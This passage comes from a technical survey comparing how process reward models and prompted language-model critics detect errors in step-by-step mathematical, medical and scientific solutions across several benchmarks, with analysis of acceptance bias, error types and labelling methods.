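Skywork-PRM-7B, a PRM built on a Qwen mathematics model, has two very different sets of results in the same paper. In the main results, it is the fourth-best PRM, with a PRMScore of 65.1, and it accepts about as many steps as it should, with a positive accuracy of 88.5% and a negative accuracy of 42.7%. In the comparison table that Song and colleagues use to discuss bias, its PRMScore is 36.2 and it rejects most steps, with a positive accuracy of 30.1% and a negative accuracy of 79.7%.

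The lower figures seem to be older. The copy of the PRMBench leaderboard that lists 16 models has 36.2 for Skywork-PRM-7B and 31.7 for Skywork-PRM-1.5B, which scores 61.1 in the current main results. The paper's detailed tables have the new figures for redundancy, contradiction, domain inconsistency and confident errors, but the old ones for circular logic, counterfactual steps, missing prerequisites and deception. The PRM averages in those last four tables also include the old figures. For example, the average PRMScore for counterfactual steps is 56.8 in the detailed table and 61.5 in the main one.

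The most likely explanation is a change in the evaluation code, either in the threshold for Skywork's scores or in how the code reads them from the model. Changing the threshold normally raises one accuracy and lowers the other, as happened here. Skywork-PRM-7B showed the same strong tendency to reject steps on another benchmark, described below, which also used the PRMBench toolkit, so the questions in PRMBench are probably not the cause.

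The correction affects the claim that PRMs perform no better than guessing. An earlier version of the text put the average for all PRMs at 50.1, which matches the average of the 11 PRMs on the leaderboard. Replacing only the two Skywork scores raises that average to 55.4. The paper still gives Skywork-7B as its example of a PRM that favours negative labels, although the newer result contradicts this.

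### Socratic-PRMBench: another set of inserted errors

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on 2,995 flawed solutions, sorted by the kind of reasoning in which the error occurs. The six kinds are restating the problem, breaking it into parts, gathering relevant facts, drawing a conclusion, checking earlier work, and combining results. These divide further into 20 types of error.

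A fine-tuned Qwen model wrote the original solutions to questions ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, and GPT-4o inserted the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each altered solution looked plausible and contained the intended error. On a 10% sample, three human annotators agreed with its judgements 93.3% of the time. Solutions average 8.7 steps, of which 3.0 are wrong, about twice the proportion in PRMBench.

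The metric is again PRMScore, and Li and colleagues state explicitly that both weights are 0.5. They tested several of the same critics:

| Critic | PRMBench: positive / negative accuracy (%) | Socratic-PRMBench: positive / negative accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 / 21.2 | 87.3 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 / 30.6 | 90.8 / 42.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5 / 61.1 | 73.3 / 56.0 |
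| Skywork-PRM-7B | 88.5 / 42.7 (older result: 30.1 / 79.7) | 22.7 / 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 / 58.2 | 83.0 / 57.5 |

ReasonEval and Qwen lean towards calling steps correct on both benchmarks. On Socratic-PRMBench they accept about 79% of steps, though only 66% are correct. This is stronger evidence of bias than the gap between their accuracies, because it shows that they approve too many steps overall.

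Math-Shepherd rejects nearly half of the correct steps on PRMBench, but only about a quarter on Socratic-PRMBench. Li and colleagues used the PRMBench toolkit for the open PRMs, so the difference may come from the solutions, which differ in length, style and difficulty. A developer therefore can't assume that a PRM strict on one set of solutions will be strict on another.

The four prompted models for which Li and colleagues report accuracy on both sound and wrong steps accept between 65% and 69% of all steps, close to the 66% that are sound. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the four, accepts 82.6% of sound steps and flags 69.0% of wrong ones. The four miss between 31% and 43% of wrong steps, but a general tendency to approve doesn't seem to be the main reason. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the prompted models lean towards calling steps correct, because each is more accurate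 on sound steps than on wrong ones.

The claim that some PRMs do worse than random also appears here, again with a baseline of 50. That baseline is less misleading than on PRMBench, because a coin flip would score about 49 here. Skywork-PRM-7B scores 43.6, but its accuracies on sound and wrong steps add up to 115.7%, whereas random guessing would give about 100%. It can therefore tell sound and wrong steps apart to some extent, and it loses most of its points by rejecting too many sound steps.

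### Do critics notice errors late?

A critic can approve the step where an error began and still reject the solution at a later step. Li and colleagues compared the positions of the real errors with those of the steps each critic flagged. Flags from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini were concentrated at later steps than the errors, which Li and colleagues interpret as a delay in noticing early mistakes. Math-Shepherd's flags were shifted towards the start, probably because it rejects many correct early steps.

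Late detection would be a serious weakness in a critic that checks a solution while a model is still writing it, because the model may build several more steps on an error before the critic flags it. It would do less harm when the critic only has to choose between finished solutions.

However, comparing two overall distributions can't show that the critic flagged a particular error late. The same shift would appear if the critic missed early errors and flagged late ones at the right step. This is quite possible here, because an error's position depends strongly on its type. On average, the first error comes at step 1.5 when it is in restating the problem and at step 7.2 when it is in combining results. Almost all the critics did worse on the types that come early, so those types may simply be harder for them.

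The PRMBench results don't suggest that late detection is universal. Song and colleagues report accuracy on the first error separately, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flags 48.5% of first errors but only 38.7% of all the steps that PRMBench marks as wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures are 64.4% and 58.2%. Llemma-PRM800k-7B does show the pattern that Li and colleagues describe, flagging 22.2% of first errors and 48.5% of all wrong steps.

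### MR-GSM8K: many models reject too much

In MR-GSM8K the critic judges whole solutions, 48% of which are sound. Zeng and colleagues report a "true positive rate" and a "true negative rate" for each model. With no examples in the prompt, Llama3-8B had a true positive rate of 3.2% and a true negative rate of 98.3%. This means it rejected nearly every solution if "positive" refers to sound solutions, but accepted nearly every solution if "positive" refers to flawed ones.

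Llama3-8B named the right first error step in 29.1% of flawed solutions. A critic gets credit for this only if it has rejected the solution, so Llama3-8B must have rejected at least 29.1% of the flawed solutions, which rules out the second reading. "Positive" therefore refers to sound solutions, and Llama3-8B accepted only 3.2% of them.

By contrast, WizardMath-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, appears to accept almost every solution. It accepted 99.3% of sound solutions and rejected 0.5% of flawed ones. But Zeng and colleagues also found that it couldn't follow the grading instructions. With examples in the prompt, its rates were 6.7% and 0.6%, so it gave the right verdict on hardly any solutions of either kind. Its first result may therefore reflect how it fills in the answer format more than how it judges solutions.

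The general chat models are more informative. The table gives their results with no examples in the prompt and with three.

| Critic | Sound solutions accepted (%): none → three | Flawed solutions rejected (%): none → three | MCC (× 100): none → three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-3.8B | 11.3 → 62.6 | 98.5 → 72.6 | 20.4 → 35.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 → 40.9 | 98.3 → 80.3 | 5.1 → 23.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6 → 89.3 | 83.0 → 66.0 | 51.3 → 56.4 |
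| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7 → 87.7 | 57.1 → 52.4 | 42.0 → 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60.1 → 88.2 | 87.2 → 61.5 | 49.4 → 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 → 99.0 | 51.7 → 8.1 | 22.5 → 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3 → 59.7 | 93.8 → 65.7 | 16.2 → 25.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1 → 88.4 | 89.8 → 44.8 | 30.0 → 36.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 84.2 | 63.3 → 67.2 |

Without examples in the prompt, seven of the nine models were better at rejecting flawed solutions than at accepting sound ones. This is a real lean towards rejection, because there were about equal numbers of flawed and sound solutions. The prompt may contribute, because it tells the model to look for key errors and misunderstandings "that led to the incorrect solution" before the model has decided whether the solution is incorrect.

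When given three examples, all nine models accepted more sound solutions and rejected fewer flawed ones. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 71% of all solutions, up from 22%. Two of the examples were correct solutions and one was flawed, and Zeng and colleagues suspected that this mix made the models more likely to accept solutions. When they varied how many of the three were correct, the verdicts changed too, which they regard as a flaw in how models judge reasoning.

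That explanation doesn't fit every model. Zeng and colleagues note that the mix shifted Phi-3 and Llama3-8B in the opposite direction from Llama3-70B. Mostly correct examples therefore can't easily explain why Phi-3 went from accepting 11% of correct solutions to accepting 63%. Perhaps the examples showed the small models that a solution can be correct.

The models' verdicts generally became more accurate as well as shifting in bias, since the MCC rose for eight of the nine models. Yet the overall MR-Score fell for five of the nine, including four whose MCC had risen. Claude 3 Sonnet's MCC rose from 30.0 to 36.5 while its MR-Score fell from 23.5 to 20.8. This is again because the MR-Score's weights favour critics that reject a lot. When Sonnet rejected a flawed solution, it named the right step 28% of the time without examples and 42% with them.

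Song and colleagues varied the number of examples given to three prompted models on PRMBench, and their scores hardly changed. GPT-4o scored 68.1 with no examples and 66.8 with two, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 67.8 and 68.8. The models' verdicts may still have changed, because a critic can become more accurate on sound steps and less accurate on wrong ones and end up with a similar PRMScore.

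### How general is the lean?

A critic can be too lenient with individual steps and still too strict with whole solutions, so the results for the two are less contradictory than they look. If a critic rejects a solution whenever it objects to any step, each additional step is another chance for a false alarm. A critic that accepts 95% of sound steps would approve only 66% of sound eight-step solutions if its mistakes were independent. With GPT-4o's positive accuracy of 82.9%, the figure would be 22%. Mistakes probably cluster in certain solutions, so the real figures should be higher.

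The evidence for a lean towards calling steps correct is strongest for some open PRMs from 2024 and 2025. ReasonEval-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accept too many steps on two benchmarks with quite different shares of errors, and both RLHFlow models do so on PRMBench. Not all PRMs lean this way. Math-Shepherd and the three Llemma models accept too few steps on PRMBench, and Skywork-PRM-7B appears balanced or extremely strict, depending on the evaluation.

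There is little evidence that prompted models as a group lean in either direction. The stronger ones accept roughly the right share of steps on Socratic-PRMBench and somewhat too few on PRMBench, and on MR-GSM8K, adding three examples to the prompt reversed the lean of several models. These are mostly older models, but the 2026 results of Sun and colleagues on natural errors are consistent with this, since prompted models missed fewer errors than PRMs but raised more false alarms before the real error. Anyone who uses a prompted critic should therefore measure its lean with the exact prompt they plan to use, on solutions with a realistic share of errors.

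## Which kinds of error do critics miss most often?

On PRMBench, trained PRMs miss redundant steps more often than prompted models do, and both often overlook missing prerequisites. The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the PRM with the highest overall score, with GPT-4o on each of the eight kinds of flaw. The figures come from Song and colleagues' detailed results from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. False alarms are the sound steps that the critic flagged, as a share of all sound steps in the same solutions.

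| Flaw | Qwen PRM: errors flagged (%) | Qwen PRM: false alarms (%) | Qwen PRM: PRMScore | GPT-4o: errors flagged (%) | GPT-4o: false alarms (%) | GPT-4o: PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 5.4 | 2.6 | 50.4 | 70.4 | 33.5 | 57.0 |
| Circular reasoning | 22.8 | 5.7 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| Counterfactual step | 50.6 | 6.8 | 73.7 | 55.4 | 11.2 | 72.0 |
| Step contradiction | 54.5 | 8.4 | 71.1 | 74.3 | 15.7 | 69.7 |
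| Domain inconsistency | 58.7 | 9.9 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 18.7 | 70.7 |
| Confident error | 64.1 | 5.7 | 78.6 | 56.5 | 9.6 | 71.1 |
| Missing prerequisite | 24.1 | 6.2 | 60.3 | 34.7 | 11.2 | 62.5 |
| Deception | 44.3 | 6.1 | 71.2 | 39.3 | 9.5 | 65.7 |

Finding more errors doesn't always bring a higher PRMScore. GPT-4o found 74% of contradictions and the Qwen model only 55%, but GPT-4o also flagged almost twice as many sound steps and scored slightly lower. On confident errors and deception, the Qwen model found more errors, flagged fewer sound steps and scored higher.

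GPT-4o flagged 70.4% of redundant steps, but it also flagged a third of the sound steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking flagged only 47.1% of redundant steps, but it raised false alarms on just 9.1% of sound ones, and its PRMScore for the category was 68.5.

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the share of errors flagged gives a fairer comparison, because a critic that guesses scores about zero no matter how often it flags errors. The next table shows this difference for 12 of the 14 PRMs and for the four proprietary models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0). It leaves out both Skywork PRMs because their rows in four of the detailed tables have older figures that disagree with the main results. The o1-mini figures come from a sample with fewer than 50 items per kind of flaw.

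| Flaw | PRMs: errors flagged (%) | PRMs: lead over guessing (points) | Proprietary models: errors flagged (%) | Proprietary models: lead over guessing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 18 | 3 | 50 | 35 |
| Circular reasoning | 29 | 7 | 46 | 25 |
| Counterfactual step | 42 | 23 | 63 | 49 |
| Step contradiction | 41 | 21 | 74 | 57 |
| Domain inconsistency | 39 | 15 | 81 | 62 |
| Confident error | 52 | 34 | 63 | 51 |
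| Missing prerequisite | 29 | 9 | 35 | 22 |
| Deception | 38 | 20 | 45 | 32 |

On redundant steps, the average PRM does barely better than guessing. Both PRMs and proprietary models are weak on circular reasoning and missing prerequisites, which are the proprietary models' two weakest categories. Their largest advantage over the PRMs is on domain inconsistency, perhaps because recognising that a rule doesn't apply takes broader knowledge than most of these PRMs have. The best PRM comes much closer to them in that category, scoring 49 points above guessing.

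People don't seem to find circular reasoning and missing prerequisites unusually hard to spot, as models do. The volunteers who took the test scored 81.7 on circular reasoning and 81.6 on missing prerequisites, and their scores across all eight kinds of flaw ranged from 80.2 to 86.1. The best model in each of those two categories scored about 18 points lower than the volunteers, compared with 7.5 to 12.7 points lower in the other six. Only one volunteer worked on each category, so these gaps are rough estimates.

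### Redundancy depends on what the critic has to judge

Some PRMs flag redundant steps less often than sound ones. RLHFlow-Mistral-8B flagged 2.4% of redundant steps and 7.7% of sound steps, and three other PRMs showed the same pattern to a smaller degree. A redundant step often repeats something the solution has already established, which makes it one of the easiest steps to confirm, so a model trained to recognise correct steps should give it a high score.

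Prompted models also had an advantage because they were told to score redundancy separately, while most PRMs produce only one score per step. The ReasonEval models are an exception, designed to judge redundancy as well as validity. ReasonEval-7B had the best PRMScore of any PRM on redundant steps (61.0), although Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B beat it in every other error category.

Asking a model to check for redundancy doesn't always work. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs received the same instructions as GPT-4o but flagged only 3.6% of redundant steps. DeepSeek-R1 itself flagged 53.3% of the redundant steps in a smaller sample.

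Results from medicine suggest that strong prompted models also overlook redundancy when they aren't asked to look for it. *MedPRMBench* asked critics only whether each step was medically correct and logically valid. Nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a PRMScore of 70.4 overall but 64.5 on solutions with redundant steps, the lowest for any of the 14 error types. This evidence is indirect because the score covers every step of a solution, and some solutions contain several kinds of error.

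Solutions with deceptive steps had the second-lowest score in the medical results, at 67.0. This is consistent with PRMBench, where proprietary models beat guessing by their third-smallest margin on deception.

### Why a missing condition is hard to see

When a solution lacks a condition, every step may still be valid. Suppose the question about pupils who walk or take the bus no longer gives the number of pupils in the year, and a solution still computes 16/64 = 1/4 and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Both calculations are right. The only fault is that the solution uses 64, which the question doesn't provide, and a critic will notice this only if it checks where each number came from.

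Sometimes neither the question nor the solution mentions the condition. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3, which is a correct solution and passes a routine check. But the division is allowed only if x isn't zero, and x = 0 is the other solution. A critic can find a contradiction by comparing two lines, but here it has to work out for itself what the step requires. PRMBench's square-root example also depends on an unstated condition.

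One of the open models that Song and colleagues prompted, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, flagged 43.8% of contradictions but only 3.3% of missing-prerequisite errors. It is a general mathematics model, not a PRM. Some of the contradictions may be unusually easy, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The stronger prompted models GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also flagged a smaller share of missing-prerequisite errors than of any other kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, flagging 45.7% of missing-prerequisite errors and 27.4% of circular-reasoning errors. On missing prerequisites, the best PRMs scored about 18 points above guessing, close behind the proprietary models, which scored 18 to 26 points above it.

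Medical reasoning shows a similar pattern, even in a critic that had practised on such errors. The researchers behind *MedPRMBench* trained a PRM on 13,740 medical solutions, half of them flawed, and tested it on new ones with the same kinds of error. Its detection rate depended heavily on the type:

| Type of error | How the researchers made it | Steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Changed a numerical value | 97.5 |
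| Ignored alternatives | Dismissed other options | 96.8 |
| Deception | Inserted a distractor | 95.5 |
| Missing safety check | Removed the check | 68.8 |
| Wrong medical evidence | Replaced a medical fact | 67.2 |
| Missing prerequisite | Deleted a needed step | 53.4 |

Two of the three error types that critics detect worst are omissions. Catching the third requires medical knowledge, because a false replacement can read as naturally as the true fact.

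### A direct test of gaps in reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested critics on solutions with missing premises, missing steps, shuffled steps and circular reasoning. Their dataset, VAIR, has 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, with 228 to 259 of each kind. Every solution keeps the correct answer to the original problem, so a critic can't find the flaw by solving that problem and comparing answers. To create missing premises, the researchers removed a fact from the question and left the solution unchanged, much as in the bus example above.

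Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Claude Fable 5 did best but gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions. GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4% and o1 to 74.8%.

All nine models did poorly on missing steps. Results varied more on missing premises, which Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled better than the other models. These results partly agree with PRMBench, but critics had more help in VAIR, where they were instructed to give 0 to a solution that invents a premise and were shown an example. The PRMBench prompt doesn't mention missing conditions, so some of PRMBench's low detection rates may come from its instructions.

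Sun, Yeo and colleagues also tested four models trained as judges, three of them PRMs. The four caught between 18% and 49% of the solutions with missing steps. The researchers suspect that scoring one step at a time gives too little weight to what came before, and they think this would make missing premises, missing steps and shuffled steps harder to catch. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B missed a flaw, the lowest step score in the solution typically stayed above 0.8, as it did for sound solutions, so a slightly stricter threshold would not have helped.

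Not every missing step in VAIR is clearly an error. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution notes that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then says he rode 25 miles between the stops, without writing 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but did not count it as an error, on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction mentally, and many teachers would probably agree.

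Participants in a 195-person study caught 74.5% of VAIR's flaws in grade-school problems but were close to chance on missing steps. Critics' low detection rates for missing steps may therefore partly reflect disagreement about how much working a solution has to show. A missing premise is a clearer error because the question has no definite answer without that premise.

### Circular reasoning: two benchmarks with opposite results

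Results from VAIR and PRMBench seem to contradict each other on circular reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 91% of VAIR's circular solutions but flagged only 16.3% of the steps labelled as circular in PRMBench.

Part of the difference comes from different counting rules. VAIR counts a solution as caught if any step scores below 0.5, while PRMBench checks every step separately. The first rule also made the PRM reject about a fifth of VAIR's sound solutions. But even when PRMBench counts only the first error in each circular solution, the PRM finds just 22.7% of those errors.

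The solutions themselves probably matter more. For VAIR, Gemini 3 Flash had to write confident academic prose that asserts the answer and avoids arithmetic where possible. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks. A critic could reject this because it contains hardly any mathematics, without recognising that the reasoning is circular.

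PRMBench's circular solutions, such as the one for the x² problem, look much more like normal working than empty assertions do, so a critic has to notice that the argument uses its conclusion as a premise. The high rate on VAIR shows that PRMs can often spot empty assertions, but it gives little evidence about whether they can spot circular reasoning when the algebra is correct.

On PRMBench, critics find the start of a circular argument more often than the rest of it. GPT-4o flagged 80.6% of first errors in this category and 66.2% of all circular steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 33.5% and 22.8%. The first few steps after the unsupported assumption may follow validly from it, so a critic that judges each inference separately may be less likely to flag them.

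Some strong models accepted even unsupported assertions. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to the solution about Jeff's trucks and credited it with a valid equation that doesn't appear in it. It flagged the invented principles, but only as unnecessary wording.

A critic can also detect a serious flaw but deduct few marks for it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human experts and language models as judges of university-level proofs. The experts consistently penalised circular reasoning and unstated assumptions, but the models sometimes identified a fatal error in their written comments and still gave generous partial credit. Benchmarks that use only scores would count such a case as a miss, even though the critic had found the error. It is therefore worth reading some of a prompted critic's comments before concluding that it can't detect a certain kind of flaw.

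### How an error-free category raises the sensitivity average

Song and colleagues conclude that simplicity, which covers redundancy and circular logic, is the hardest of PRMBench's three groups. For the proprietary models, that ranking holds only because the sensitivity group includes the multiple-solutions category, which contains no errors and inflates the group's average.

| Average PRMScore | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Sensitivity without multiple solutions |
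|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 PRMs | 51.7 | 60.0 | 69.7 | 57.0 |
| Four proprietary models | 63.3 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 63.6 |

Both kinds of critic score highest on sensitivity only if the error-free category is included. When it is excluded, both score lower on sensitivity than on soundness, and the proprietary models score about the same on sensitivity as on simplicity.

The multiple-solutions category raises the sensitivity average most for critics that approve almost everything. MetaMath-13B flagged only 6.3% of all wrong steps on PRMBench, but its sensitivity average is 65.5. Without that category, the average of the remaining two, missing prerequisites and deception, would be 48.6. Song and colleagues cite ReasonEval-34B's 73.1 as an example of relatively good performance on sensitivity, but its average for the same two categories is 61.0.

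### Does the position of an error matter?

Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B are better at catching later errors, while the proprietary models detected errors about equally well at every position. The results by category fit this finding, though eight categories are too few for a firm conclusion. Across the categories, the share of errors that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged has a correlation of 0.58 with the average position of the first error. For GPT-4o, the correlation is about zero.

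Where an error appears in a solution may contribute to the PRMs' good results on confident errors, but it can't explain their trouble with missing prerequisites. The Qwen model flagged 24% of missing-prerequisite errors and 59% of domain inconsistencies, though they start at similar points on average (steps 6.2 and 6.8). It also flagged 5% of redundant steps and 51% of counterfactual steps, though these two types first appear at nearly the same point.

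It is also unclear whether PRMs judge late steps more accurately or just more harshly. Song and colleagues compared positions only for wrong steps, so a PRM whose scores drifted downwards through every solution would show the same improvement. In the cosine problem, both Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval rejected the last step, which is labelled correct. One solution is weak evidence, but reporting how often PRMs reject correct steps at each position as well would easily settle the question.

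### Results in biology, chemistry and physics

PRMBench-STEM has 2,342 items in biology, 1,543 in chemistry and 1,619 in physics. The solutions are shorter than in PRMBench, averaging about seven steps, of which 2.5 to 2.8 are wrong. The published results cover only PRMs and open prompted models, so they can't show whether the proprietary models keep their advantage on redundancy.

Most PRMs remained weak at detecting redundancy in all three sciences. In biology, five of them, including both Qwen models, had PRMScores between 42.8 and 43.0 on redundant steps. This narrow range suggests that all five approved almost every step. ReasonEval-7B, which judges redundancy separately, had the highest redundancy score in each subject, with 74.5 in biology, 69.4 in chemistry and 71.5 in physics. This is further evidence that PRMs can detect redundancy if their developers train them to do so.

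The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, detected missing prerequisites much better in the three sciences than in mathematics, scoring between 72.9 and 75.5 compared with 60.3. The larger share of wrong steps in the sciences doesn't explain the difference. If the PRM had been as accurate as on PRMBench and about 37% of steps were wrong, it would have scored about 57.

Leaving out a condition may produce a plainly false statement more often in science than in mathematics, such as a law applied outside its range. This is a guess, because Song and colleagues don't print any science examples. The average PRM did no better on missing prerequisites in science than in mathematics, which suggests that only stronger PRMs could use whatever made these errors easier to detect.

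The PRMs that do worse on science are mainly those that approve nearly every step, although Song and colleagues describe PRMs as weaker on science overall. RLHFlow-Mistral-8B scored 54.4 on PRMBench but about 46 in each science, and the score for approving every step drops by roughly the same amount. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did better in the sciences, scoring between 71.1 and 73.7, compared with 68.2 on PRMBench.

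That rise may not carry over to errors that models make on their own. On LSR-Ben, whose science and logic solutions contain natural errors, Sun and colleagues found that the best PRM, again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trailed the best prompted model by more than it did in mathematics. Two PRMs with training beyond mathematics, VersaPRM and Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL, did better there than mathematical PRMs of the same size. When a PRM checks real scientific reasoning, the subjects it was trained on may therefore matter more than its score on PRMBench-STEM.

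## What causes these failures, and what has reduced them?

Researchers have attributed these failures to four causes: training data in which most steps are correct, labels that treat unneeded steps as acceptable, badly placed thresholds, and step labels estimated from final answers. The evidence is strongest for the last cause. Better labels have brought the clearest gains on natural errors, while training on pairs of steps has helped mainly on PRMBench.

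### Training data with mostly correct steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute PRMs' tendency to approve steps to an imbalance in the training data. By their count, 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. Most flawed solutions contain several good steps before the first bad one. A PRM trained to predict each label separately therefore gets far more examples of correct steps than incorrect ones, and may learn to give doubtful steps high scores.

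Qwen's developers made the imbalance worse in one respect. To avoid confusing the model, they removed every step after the first error, so each flawed solution contributed only one negative step (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). PRMBench also labels the steps after the first error, and on it Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flags 37.8% of first errors but only 30.6% of all wrong steps.

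The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because some PRMs accept too many steps and others too few, even when trained on the same data. Song and colleagues tested three PRMs trained on PRM800K. On PRMBench, where 84% of steps are correct, ReasonEval-7B accepts 93% of steps, ReasonEval-34B 75% and Llemma-PRM800k-7B 64%. A PRM that copied the 73% in its training data would also accept too few.

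An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They continued training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that followed the same partial solution, so the two labels were equally common. Ordinary training on each step's label reduced the share of wrong PRMBench steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 67.3%. Training on the same pairs with a loss that compares the two steps reduced it to 61.8%. Balancing the labels therefore did little on its own. It might do more if a PRM were trained on balanced data from the start, since a short extra round of training can't be expected to undo everything the model learned before.

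### Thresholds set for other data

A threshold that suits one set of solutions can be wrong for another. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), who introduced the ReasonEval models in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, used two thresholds for the same kind of score. When they tested how well ReasonEval finds errors, they counted a step as valid if it scored at least 0.5. When they estimated how many correct answers on MATH rested on flawed reasoning, they lowered the threshold to 0.25.

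They chose 0.25 partly by having people check solutions from two 13-billion-parameter models, Abel and WizardMath. Among solutions with correct answers, the checkers found errors in 29.2% of Abel's and 28.3% of WizardMath's. With the threshold at 0.25, ReasonEval's estimates were 29.8% and 31.3%. The close match suggests that a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected too many of these solutions, but it isn't independent evidence that 0.25 is right, because the same checks helped to set it.

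In some cases, changing the threshold would not help much. On ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues found that RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 98.4% of the sound solutions to grade-school problems but only 51.0% of those to OlympiadBench problems. Longer solutions may explain part of the drop. But the PRM also located only 10.1% of the errors on the harder problems, compared with 24.2% on the grade-school ones. With a stricter threshold, it would have found more errors but rejected even more sound solutions.

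### Labels from sampled continuations

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so Math-Shepherd estimates the labels automatically. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and labels the step according to how many of these continuations reach the known answer. Researchers call this *Monte Carlo estimation*.

Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step. Their *soft* label was the share that reached the right answer. Their *hard* label was positive if at least one did and negative if none did. If each continuation has a chance q of reaching the answer, a step gets a positive hard label with probability

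1 − (1 − q)⁸.

This formula does not depend on whether the step is valid. In the bus solution, striking out the sixes in 16/64 happens to give the right value, so almost every continuation will reach the right answer. The table compares this step with two others, using assumed values of q.

| Step | Valid? | Continuations that reach the answer (%) | Chance of a positive label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
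| 16/64 = 1/4, by striking out the sixes | No | 99 | 100 |
| 26/64 = 2/4, by the same trick | No | 10 | 57 |
| A sound first step in an olympiad problem | Yes | 5 | 34 |

In the second row, one continuation in ten corrects the mistake by starting again, which is enough to make a positive label more likely than not. In the third row, the step is valid, but the model that writes the continuations usually can't solve the problem, so about two thirds of such steps would get a negative label. Both invalid steps are therefore more likely to get a positive label than the valid one.

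Zhang and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing a PRM from a *value model*. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer. Sampled labels are suitable for training a value model. They also can't train a PRM to flag redundant steps, because a solution can still reach the correct answer after a true but useless statement.

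### Comparing sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with labels from different sources and evaluating them on ProcessBench. The last two columns show results on ProcessBench's hardest problems.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Average F1 | F1 on GSM8K | Omni-MATH: errors located (%) | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted (%) |
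|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
| Sampling (Qwen's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Model judge (same Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. Labels from the judge, a general model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) that checked each step, gave a better PRM overall, but labels from sampling gave a better one on GSM8K. This fits the explanation above, because on easy problems the sampling model can finish almost any sound solution, so a failure to reach the answer usually means that something went wrong earlier.

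Human labels gave the best average with the least data, even though they covered only MATH problems. However, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) notes that PRM800K's human labellers only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. The true share is probably lower, because 75% was the minimum for each labeller.

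PRMs trained on sampled labels can be too lenient or too strict. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted nearly everything, while the one trained on Qwen's sampled data rejected almost half of the sound solutions. Math-Shepherd's problems come only from GSM8K and MATH. Qwen's much larger set of questions may have included more problems that were too hard for the model completing the solutions, which would have caused many correct steps to be labeled as wrong. Both PRMs were poor at locating errors.

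The clearest evidence comes from the 521 solutions in ProcessBench that, like the bus example, have a correct answer but a faulty step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 9.6% of those from MATH, 4.3% from OlympiadBench and 1.2% from Omni-MATH. The same base model trained on human labels located 50.0%, 31.7% and 28.2%. Sampled labels mark most of these faulty steps as correct, so a PRM trained on them would be expected to miss such errors.

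### Filtering by agreement

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed combining sampled labels with the model judge's labels. They kept a solution for training only if both methods agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

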